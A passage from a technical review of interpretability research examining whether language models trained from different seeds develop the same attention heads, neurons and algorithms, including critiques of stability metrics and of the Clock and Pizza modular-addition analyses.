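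Unreliable heuristics can combine into a reliable method. For example, "the result is between 150 and 159" and "the result ends in 8" are both heuristics, and together they give exactly 158. A complete set of such ranges and final digits would identify every answer up to 1,000, and most people would accept that as an algorithm. The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found may be part of something like it. The disagreement over whether a model uses heuristics or an algorithm is therefore less about whether the parts are crude than about whether they cover the whole task and combine correctly throughout it.

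Researchers can test that by looking at which comparisons a model gets wrong. Since 110 cm equals 1.1 m, a model that converts units correctly and then compares should do about equally well on 110 cm versus 1.2 m and 1.1 m versus 1.2 m. A model that adds up cues should do worse on the first pair, where the larger number and the larger unit point to different answers. In the second pair the units match, so the number cue alone gives the right answer.

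## Do independently trained models use the same heads and neurons?

Two training runs can perform about equally well on a task but rely on different attention heads. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. In one run, one head carried the answer to the test task, and in another, five heads did, although the two models had similar accuracy (99% and 97%).

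He and colleagues found these sets by activation patching between prompts with different answers. A set of heads counted as sufficient if patching it switched the model to the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. This cutoff can exaggerate small differences, since a head that succeeds 91% of the time passes but one that succeeds 89% of the time doesn't. The cutoff could easily account for a difference between two heads and three, but it is less likely to explain a difference between one and five.

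Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested whether the starting weights determine where heads form. They trained a 12-layer language model three times, starting each layer with the same random weights in every run. The runs differed in the order of the data, the starting vectors for each token, and the way text was split into tokens. Because each head started with the same weights in all three models, heads could be compared by position without first being matched. The models formed induction heads, which complete repeated sequences, in 12 positions in total, and no two models had an induction head in the same position.

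Fittschen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with layers from a model they had trained on English text. That model already had induction heads, which mostly stayed where they were in the new runs, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.83. So the starting weights didn't determine where these heads formed, but once they had formed, further training mostly left them in place.

Lists of important heads can also differ because a search missed some of them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) applied one search method to six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model and got a different set of heads each time. For one seed, the method picked four heads in layer 0, the first layer. For another, it picked four heads in layers 6 and 7, and ablating them cut that model's task score from 0.526 to 0.273. Ablating random heads in those layers had almost no effect. But ablating the second model's layer-0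 heads with the same index numbers as those picked for the first seed cut its score to 0.251, so it also depends on layer-0 heads that the method didn't pick. The random ablations in layers 6 and 7 can't rule out that removing any four layer-0 heads would do similar damage.

### Comparing attention heads in 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made a much larger comparison, which doesn't depend on any particular task. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-2-style language models. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and with one of two optimisers (procedures that use the loss to update the weights). They trained each of these from 50 seeds. They trained the other two, which were the size of GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads), from five seeds per optimiser.

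For every prompt, an attention head produces a table showing how much each token attends to itself and to each earlier token. The rows and columns stand for tokens in the prompt, so they mean the same thing in every model. Researchers can compare these tables directly, without first aligning the models' internal coordinates. The stability score for a head in a chosen reference run takes four steps:

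1. Pick a head in the same layer of a second run, and compute the cosine similarity between the two heads' attention tables on one prompt.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in that layer of the second run, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with all the other runs, and average the results.

In one formula, the stability of head $i$ in reference run $m$ is

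$$S_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is the set of prompts, $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's attention table on prompt $p$, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of run $n$. Suppose a head has average similarities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4 with three candidates in a second run. Its score for that run is 0.9. If its best match in a third run scores 0.7, its stability over the two runs is 0.8.

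In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was always near the middle.

Little of the dip is due to heads forming one layer earlier or later in one run than in another. Bali and colleagues tested this by comparing each head with every head in every layer of the other run. Middle-layer heads had more of their best matches in neighbouring layers than other heads did, but the scores rose only slightly and the dip remained.

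### The effect of weight decay

The two optimisers were Adam, a standard choice, and AdamW, which adds weight decay. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without them, but made little difference in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. The models' perplexity, which measures how poorly they predict text, hardly changed. How much heads vary between seeds therefore depends partly on training settings, and two labs could find different levels of stability in the same architecture even if their models perform about equally well.

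Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. (With only two layers, a correlation can only be 1 or −1, so it doesn't measure the strength of the relationship.) AdamW also kept the heads' outputs smaller. This fits the idea that growing weights make runs diverge, but AdamW affects all the weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the query weights.

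Heads can form in different places even when their attention patterns are more similar. Fittschen and colleagues also trained with AdamW, and their induction heads still had no positions in common. The stability score doesn't count differences in position within a layer, because a head can match any other head in that layer.

### Do the unstable heads matter?

The instability of some heads between runs would be a minor concern if those heads contributed little, so Bali and colleagues ablated each head in a reference run and measured the rise in perplexity. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the heads' stability. A negative correlation means that removing the less stable heads raised perplexity more.

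The correlations moved in the negative direction in deeper layers, and Bali and colleagues conclude from this that unstable heads become more important with depth. However, they describe the correlations for individual layers as "small and somewhat noisy", and each is based on only 8 to 16 heads. The lay summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* limits the claim to "some deeper layers". The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that unstable heads are always unimportant, but it doesn't establish that the most important heads are the hardest to reproduce.

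### Why the dip is hard to interpret

A best-match score depends on how varied a layer's heads are. If all eight heads in a layer attend to the first token of the prompt in both runs, each head matches every head in the other run almost perfectly, so the layer scores close to 1. If the eight heads all do different things and a second run reproduces six of them, the two without a counterpart lower the average, even though the runs share six kinds of head instead of one.

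Bali and colleagues measured how closely each head resembled the others in its layer, and found that heads varied most in the middle layers, where stability was lowest. Some of the dip in stability may therefore come from this variety, even if training produces each kind of head equally reliably.

Several heads can also share the same match. If the reference run has eight heads that attend to the previous token and the second run has only one, all eight get a high score. If the second run were the reference, its seven other heads might score poorly. A one-to-one pairing, like the weight matching that Li and Shen use, would expose this difference.

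Another problem is that unrelated heads don't score zero. The first token in a prompt can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention table is the same for every head. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token, their tables agree only in the first two rows. Their cosine similarity is then $2/n$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall would occur anyway, because even very different heads score fairly high on short prompts.

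These problems affect the comparison of optimisers less, because both sides use the same architecture and prompts. That comparison would still mislead if weight decay made the heads within a layer more alike. In every comparison, the score measures only where a head attends, and two heads with the same attention table can copy different information from the tokens they attend to.

### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

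Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and writes to. They recorded it after each attention step and found it consistently more similar between runs than the attention heads were. They suggest this helps explain how models with different heads produce similar outputs.

The idea is plausible, because the outputs of different heads can add up to a similar total. But Bali and colleagues measured the heads by the cosine similarity of their attention tables and the residual stream by CKA. These scales aren't comparable, so we can't tell which varies more from a score of 0.9 on one and 0.7 on the other. CKA is also more lenient, since it compares whole layers, while the head score requires a counterpart for each head.

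Applying CKA to the combined output of each layer's heads would be a fairer comparison. It would still favor the residual stream, which contains the input tokens' own vectors, and both models receive these for the same text. The result shows that two models can have similar residual streams when their individual heads match less well, but we can't use it to measure the size of the difference.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

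Research on neurons has dealt with chance matches more directly. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They recorded the activity of every MLP neuron over 100 million tokens of text, then found the most strongly correlated neuron for each neuron in one model in each of the other four models of the same size.

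With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by luck. The layers may also hold similar information without dividing it between neurons in the same way. To allow for both, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in the other models with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer, and searched for the best match again. The difference between the two is the excess correlation:

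$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_{j\in N(m)}\rho_{i,j}-\max_{j\in N_R(m)}\bar\rho_{i,j}\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{i,j}$ is the correlation with an actual neuron in $N(m)$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}$ is the correlation with a random mixture in $N_R(m)$. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best correlations average 0.75 with actual neurons and 0.15 with random mixtures has an excess of 0.60, so it counts as universal.

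In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Neurons with a good match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

The universal neurons also tended to have unusually large weights and to be inactive on most tokens but strongly active on a few. Many had a clear interpretation. For example, one responded almost only when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded in medical texts. Others seemed to affect the output in a particular way, such as by making years between 1700 and 2050 less likely. Non-universal neurons typically had a bell-shaped distribution of input values, as one would expect from neurons that mix many signals.

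The test compares individual neurons, and most of them have no close counterpart. The models may still share more than 1% to 5% of what they have learned. If one neuron in Model A responds to commas and three neurons in Model B each respond to some of them, the neuron in A may fail the test. A neuron also fails if its best match scores 0.75 but random mixtures reach 0.40, which suggests that the other model has much of the same information in a different arrangement.

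Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used the same basic method to follow five GPT-2 small models through training. They compared one model with each of the others separately, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. The share of universal neurons depended heavily on the cutoff, but rose slightly over time for all three cutoffs they tried:

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
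|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 200,000 | 11.0% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| 300,000 | 11.3% | 5.7% | 2.4% |

Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. At the 0.5 cutoff, the share of neurons that were universal had already reached more than four-fifths of its final value by the first snapshot. But that snapshot was taken a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show when most of these neurons formed or whether they formed at the same time in each model.

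More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next snapshot. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while layers 3 to 5 had more turnover. The middle layers again look less stable, this time on a measure that subtracts a baseline. But this measures persistence within a run rather than agreement between runs, so it is only weak evidence for the dip in head stability.

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. Zeroing all the non-universal neurons had little effect. This is surprising because they make up about 95% of the neurons. Taken at face value, the result means that GPT-2 small could lose nearly all its MLP neurons and its predictions would hardly change.

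Part of the contrast comes from the first layer, where removing universal neurons did far more damage than in later layers. But universal neurons still had larger effects in comparisons within single layers. A follow-up should remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from each layer, with similar weights and activity. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether recurrence across seeds is itself linked to importance or whether large weights explain both.

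### When heads appear, and where

To study differences between seeds, researchers need several versions of the same model trained from different seeds, which few developers release. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Overall, it found that performance, internal representations and training dynamics were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Bali and colleagues have also released the weights of the models they trained.

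Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used the Pythia seeds to test a more precise account of what it means for two models to have the same circuit. He distinguishes five kinds of correspondence, and tested two of them on heads that attend to the previous token:

| Kind of correspondence | What the two models share | Result for previous-token heads |
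|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | No test |
| Developmental | Parts that appear at the same point in training | Strong agreement |
| Positional | Parts in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Limited agreement |
| Relational | Parts that interact with other parts in the same way | No test |
| Configurational | Parts with a similar geometry in weights or activations | No test |

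Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, regards functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Trott explains that this could mean that knocking out the circuit changes both models' behaviour in a similar way. Because head numbers are arbitrary, a head's position here means its layer.

The experiment covered nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott gave the models English stories and measured the average attention that each head paid to the previous token:

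$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{A_h(2,1)+A_h(3,2)+\dots+A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}$$

where $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the token before it, in a text of $n$ tokens. A score of 1 would mean that the head attends to nothing else. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher top scores. The layers where these heads formed varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

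The correlation of 0.99 is a coarse measure of timing, because Trott used only 16 snapshots of each model, most of them from the first 1,000 steps. Two curves that stay low and then rise between the same two snapshots will correlate very strongly, even if one rose hundreds of steps before the other. Each curve also tracks whichever head scores highest at each snapshot, so it can be smooth even if the top head changes. Trott didn't ablate the heads, so the agreement covers where they attend but not what they contribute.

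In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how models do a less basic task, working out the meaning of an ambiguous word. In "marinated lamb", the first word shows that the lamb is food, while "friendly lamb" suggests an animal. They searched for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it and checked whether this attention developed along with the model's ability to separate the two meanings.

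The search was repeated in nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, this time with 154 snapshots each. In every seed, attention to the helpful word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest. The layer was less consistent than the timing but far from random, since the top head was never in any of the model's other four layers.

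The two studies may partly describe the same heads. The helpful word always comes directly before the ambiguous one in these sentences, so a plain previous-token head would pass the test. Rivière and Trott checked this in the model's main release by changing the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb". One of the model's two main heads still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to "of". They didn't run this check on the other seeds, so some of the word-sense heads there may have been previous-token heads.

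Ablation provided the causal evidence that Trott's experiment lacked. In the main 14-million-parameter model, disabling the two heads reduced the model's ability to separate meanings more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. Similar ablations had about one-thirtieth the effect in the 410-million-parameter model, probably because other heads could do the same work. But these tests covered only the main release of each model, so the causal evidence comes from one seed per size.

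Similarities between training runs can be easier to see at a coarser scale than individual heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measured how sensitive each head is to each token in models trained from four seeds. For each seed, it plotted the tokens on a two-dimensional map that placed tokens with similar effects across the heads close together. All four maps had the same broad shape and developed in similar ways, though they differed in detail. Renumbering the heads wouldn't change which tokens have similar effects, so the maps can agree even if no head matches the head with the same number in another model. The comparison is mostly visual, and the study examined only one of the seeds closely.

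### Heads that change jobs during training

The heads responsible for a behaviour can also change within a single training run. When Rivière and Trott ablated the two word-sense heads separately, removing one did more damage early in training and removing the other did more later, a shift they call "passing the baton".

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had already documented such changes in larger models. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, John and Mary go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary".

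In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 helped the model continue sequences such as numbers or days of the week, but it lost this role late in training as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. The model's performance stayed roughly the same throughout. Fittschen and colleagues saw induction heads stay in place, but they trained for at most 300 million words, far less than the 30 billion tokens after which the name-copying head stopped.

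Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm changed along with the heads. At the end of training, the model solved the name task in three steps. Some heads detected that "John" had appeared twice, others used this to steer attention away from "John", and a final group copied "Mary" to the output or lowered the score of the repeated name. For each step, they measured how much of the model's performance depended on the link between one group of heads and the next. They repeated this throughout training, identifying the heads in each group afresh each time.

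The links remained important even as the set of heads changed. They generally accounted for more than 50% of the relevant effect, and the final group for more than 70%. The same three steps appeared in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences in the kinds of heads involved.

These percentages allow for other ways of reaching the answer, and Tigges and colleagues looked only for the algorithm they had found at the end of training. They also compared snapshots and model sizes, not seeds. When a head takes over a function during training, the rest of the network already supports the existing algorithm, which makes it easier for that algorithm to persist. Two runs from different seeds don't share this history, so stability within each run doesn't establish that separate runs will arrive at the same algorithm.

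## Can models built from different parts still run the same algorithm?

Two models could run the same algorithm even if different heads and neurons carry out its steps. To check whether they do, researchers compare what information the models' hidden states contain and how it changes from one step to the next. The comparison has to allow for models that hold the same information in different coordinates.

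### The same information in different coordinates

Suppose Models A and B each use two dimensions to hold two properties of the input. Model A keeps each property on its own axis. Model B holds the same points rotated by about 53 degrees, so $(x, y)$ in A becomes $(0.6x-0.8y,\; 0.8x+0.6y)$ in B:

| Input | Point in A | Point in B | B read along its first axis | B read along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
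| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

In Model A, the first axis gives 1, 0 and −1 as the three inputs' values for the first property. The same axis in Model B gives wrong values for all three, although B has lost no information. Reading B along the rotated direction gives the right values.

The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation from data. Put the centred hidden states of A and B in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input, and look for the rotation that brings $Y$ closest to $X$:

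$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert YR-X\rVert_F$$

The solution uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. (Both here and in Procrustes, a "rotation" may include a reflection.) If $Y^\top X=U\Sigma V^\top$, then $R=UV^\top$, which keeps the rotations and drops the stretch. In the example,

$$Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}-0.4&-5.2\\2.8&6.4\end{pmatrix}$$

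Rotating B's points by an angle $\theta$ brings them closest to A's when $6\cos\theta+8\sin\theta$ is largest, where 6 is −0.4 + 6.4 and 8 is 2.8 + 5.2. The maximum is at $\cos\theta=0.6$ and $\sin\theta=0.8$, where the rotated points match A's exactly. Procrustes allows only rotation, while CCA also allows uneven stretching, so a close Procrustes fit is stronger evidence that two sets of hidden states are alike.

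McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted rotations between the residual streams of nine seeds of Pythia-70M. An SAE trained on one seed failed on the others, and in most layers its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average hidden state. After the rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random because their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, and a random rotation in the stream's 512 dimensions would have a distance of about $\sqrt{2\cdot512}=32$.

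The reconstruction scores are weak evidence for McCann's conclusion that trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation. In a smaller experiment, on models that track brackets, the SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with matching mean and covariance. A good score therefore shows mainly that the high-variance directions align. A stricter test measures how well each latent's activity on the same tokens correlates between the two models. On Pythia, the rotation raised this correlation from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so it recovers only part of what the latents respond to.

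The paper also finds that about 98% of latents in one seed's SAE have a counterpart in another seed's SAE that points in a similar direction, even without any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, which would make a feature's direction in one model's residual stream unrelated to its direction in the other's. Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. Even the best match among several thousand latents would usually be below 0.2, but the average best match on Pythia was above 0.9. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights and stayed close to them during training, which would make their directions match regardless of what the models had learned. McCann doesn't report whether the SAEs shared an initialisation seed, so the 98% figure can't count as evidence of shared features.

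### Finding the part of a hidden state that a task needs

A rotation aligns whole hidden states, but much of a hidden state may have nothing to do with the task. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, introduced Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), which looks for a small subspace that a model needs for a particular task. It works as follows:

1. **Activations.** Run $N$ inputs through the model and record the hidden states at one layer. After centring, they form a matrix $H$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns, one for each dimension.
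2. **Jacobians.** For each input, calculate how much each of $K$ task outputs would change after a tiny change in each dimension. These slopes form a matrix $J$ with $NK$ rows and $D$ columns.
3. **Singular value decomposition.** Compute $HJ^\top=U\Sigma V^\top$. The singular values in $\Sigma$ are large for directions that both vary between inputs and affect the output.
4. **Projection.** Map the first $r$ columns of $U$ back into the hidden state as $H^\top U_r$. The directions this produces span the core. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace, then $P=QQ^\top$ projects any hidden state onto the core.
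5. **Ablation.** Replace each hidden state $h$ with $Ph$, which keeps only the core. If the model still does the task, the core is sufficient. Then replace $h$ with $h-Ph$, which removes the core. If performance falls to about chance, the core is necessary.
6. **Fitted operator.** Write the hidden state in core coordinates, $z=Q^\top h$, and fit a matrix $A$ that predicts each step from the previous one, $z_{t+1}\approx Az_t$.

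For step 3, suppose one direction has a spread of 10 across inputs but no effect on the output. A second has a spread of 1 and an effect of 5 per unit, and a third has a spread of 0.01 and an effect of 20 per unit. Multiplying spread by effect gives 0, 5 and 0.2, so ACE ranks the second direction highest. Principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by variance alone, would rank the first highest.

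The eigenvalues of the operator $A$ in step 6 describe how it stretches and rotates the space, and they stay the same when a change of coordinates $V$ turns $A$ into $VAV^{-1}$. Researchers can therefore compare eigenvalues between models without aligning the hidden states first.

### When the task forces models to agree

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds on sequences from a four-state Markov chain. At each step, the sequence stays in its current state with probability 0.75 or moves to the next state in a fixed cycle with probability 0.25. The best possible accuracy is 75%, and all three models reached 74.8%.

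The models' weights had almost nothing in common, but in each model ACE found a 3-dimensional core in the 64-dimensional hidden state. Keeping only the core left accuracy unchanged, and removing it cut accuracy to about 25%, which is chance. The cores occupied different directions, with a subspace overlap of 0.02 to 0.04. Identical subspaces would have an overlap of 1, and two random 3-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of about 3/64, or 0.05.

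However, the contents of the cores matched closely. Schiffman reports an average CCA correlation near 0.99, although the correlations listed for each pair of models average 0.975 to 0.985. The fitted operators also had almost the same eigenvalues as the chain, $0.75\pm0.25i$ and 0.5. Schiffman concludes that the models route their computation through a shared, minimal core that encodes the chain's dynamics.

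Most of this agreement could follow from the models' good performance. The best prediction depends only on the current state, so there are four correct lists of probabilities. Each list adds up to 1, which leaves three independent numbers, and a near-optimal predictor has to produce all three. The natural way is to place the four states at four separate points in a 3-dimensional core. As long as the points don't lie in one plane, a linear map plus a shift will take the four points in one model exactly onto those in another. CCA ignores linear maps and shifts, so it would give a score close to 1 however each model worked out the current state.

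The eigenvalues have a similar explanation. Suppose the core represents state $i$ as the point $c_i$. The average next point is then $0.75\,c_i+0.25\,c_{i+1}$, because the sequences stay in the same state with probability 0.75 and advance to the next with probability 0.25. The fitted operator reproduces these averages, so it has the chain's eigenvalues. The next hidden state is computed using the actual next token, not the model's prediction, so a lookup table that stored only the current token, and nothing about what tends to follow it, would produce the same eigenvalues.

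ACE is based on the theory of linear systems, in which the smallest systems with the same input–output behaviour are always identical up to a change of coordinates. If transformers were linear, finding matching cores would therefore provide no evidence beyond the matching outputs. Transformers aren't linear, so their cores can in principle differ even when their outputs match, but this task allows little difference.

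In a follow-up with 12 seeds, Schiffman compared the cores with random subspaces and with cores from untrained models:

| | First correlation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Cores from untrained models | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

The first two correlations are high even without a working core, so only the third, which was 0.95 for the trained models, is informative. Random subspaces and untrained models also failed the ablation tests, so ACE doesn't find a working core everywhere. But a test of convergence has to show that two successful models could have disagreed, and these controls can't show that.

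The models' behaviour doesn't completely determine how they represent the four states. Transformers convert their output scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so a model could get very close to the right probabilities with two dimensions, by placing the states at the corners of a square. The trained models also used a third dimension, a small fact about training that can't be learned from their outputs alone.

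### Different rotations in modular addition

Models that solve modular addition correctly can differ more from one another. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 53. The models first memorised the training sums, then around epoch 800 suddenly began to solve sums they hadn't seen, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Compact cores appeared at the same time.

Schiffman averaged the core states for each answer and fitted an operator that maps the average for answer $c$ to the average for $c+1$. After grokking, the operator's eigenvalues lay on a circle of radius 1, so it rotates the core without shrinking or stretching it. Each rotation, or mode, turns by $k/53$ of a circle when the answer goes up by one, where $k$ is a whole number fixed for that mode. All three models used rotations, but with different values of $k$ and different numbers of modes.

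Part of this result is also automatic. Adding 1 to the answer 53 times returns it to its starting value, so an operator that fits perfectly must have eigenvalues on the unit circle. In a core with 52 dimensions, some operator of this kind fits almost any arrangement of the 53 averages. In a core of about 15 dimensions, which these models had soon after grokking, one fits only if the averages form a few rotating patterns, so the result is informative while the core is small.

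The cores stayed compact when Schiffman turned weight decay off after grokking, but with continued weight decay they grew to about 50 dimensions and approached the maximum of 26 modes. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task didn't grow, but more had to be removed before the models failed, which suggests that they had added redundant copies of the same computation. Two models that both use rotations can therefore differ in how much of the core can be removed before they fail.

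Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, also found that networks used the same method with different parts, in a wider family of tasks. They trained networks to combine elements of a group, which is a set of operations where doing one after another gives an operation that is also in the set. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form a group, and modular addition is another example.

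Their proposed algorithm relies on representations, which assign each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores every possible answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c=ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, where $w$ sets how far each step turns.

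Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each. In the network they examined most closely, removing the predicted matrix product for one representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. However, across 50 seeds of the five-object task, different networks used different representations. They most often used two, but some used more, and one of the six non-trivial representations never appeared.

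Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality and against strong. Their models trained from different seeds ran the same algorithm with different representations, much as the three models in the ACE experiment used rotations with different modes.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can also differ in how they combine the two numbers. Both methods they describe place each number on a circle, with $a$ at the point $(\cos wa,\sin wa)$.

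The Clock method adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, as in

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$

The score for an answer $c$ is then $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the correct sum.

The Pizza method averages the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 2 + 2, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 all make 4. Their midpoints all lie in the direction of 2 o'clock, at distances of 1, 0.87 and 0.5 from the centre. The midpoint for 10 + 6, which also makes 4, lies on the same line but on the other side of the centre. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is on, and it can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication. The scores are approximately

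$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is a weakness when the two points are opposite each other, as in 11 + 5, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $w$, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

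Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that added modulo 59. The first had constant attention, which makes multiplication difficult, and the second had ordinary, learned attention. When they kept only one circle in each model's embeddings, the first model's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs $a$ and $b$, while the second model's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the first model's one-circle scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The first model got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

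Architecture had more influence than chance on which method the models learned. As Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced constant attention with learned attention, the models switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider models needed more learned attention to switch. They report that starting weights can matter too, but the experiment is better evidence about differences between architectures than about differences between seeds. The two methods also don't cover every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had embeddings circular enough for this analysis.

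### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the two kinds of network run different algorithms. They start from evidence that each first-layer neuron receives approximately

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts specific to that neuron. They then study all the neurons with the same $w$ as a group. If each neuron's two shifts are equal, its input can be rewritten as

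$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

The group then depends on only two numbers, the sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. The possible inputs form a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the group depends on four numbers and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the circle that the Clock method requires at this point.

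Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the models that Zhong's team released as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In the group of neurons they plotted from each model, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance and formed a disc. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. With both constant and learned attention, these pairs were usually close to $a=b$, as equal shifts predict, and the two distributions were nearly the same. Only a network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus.

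This is strong evidence against the Clock's circle in the first layer of the learned-attention model, but the models' output scores still differ. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference between $a$ and $b$, as a share of its overall variation. That share was 0.17 for the Pizza model and 0.85 for the Clock model. Both sets of measurements can be right, because two networks can start from the same disc and process it differently in later steps.

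Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the torus network as using the same kind of solution, because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. This is a looser standard than requiring a change of coordinates, which would preserve all the information. Each point on the torus identifies both $a$ and $b$, but the projection sends 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 to the same point on the disc.

The two methods look alike when described still more abstractly. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Clock and Pizza models both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify a number from 0 to 14. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of regularly spaced answers, such as answers about four apart for one group in the Pizza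 model. Only the correct answer fits every group's set.

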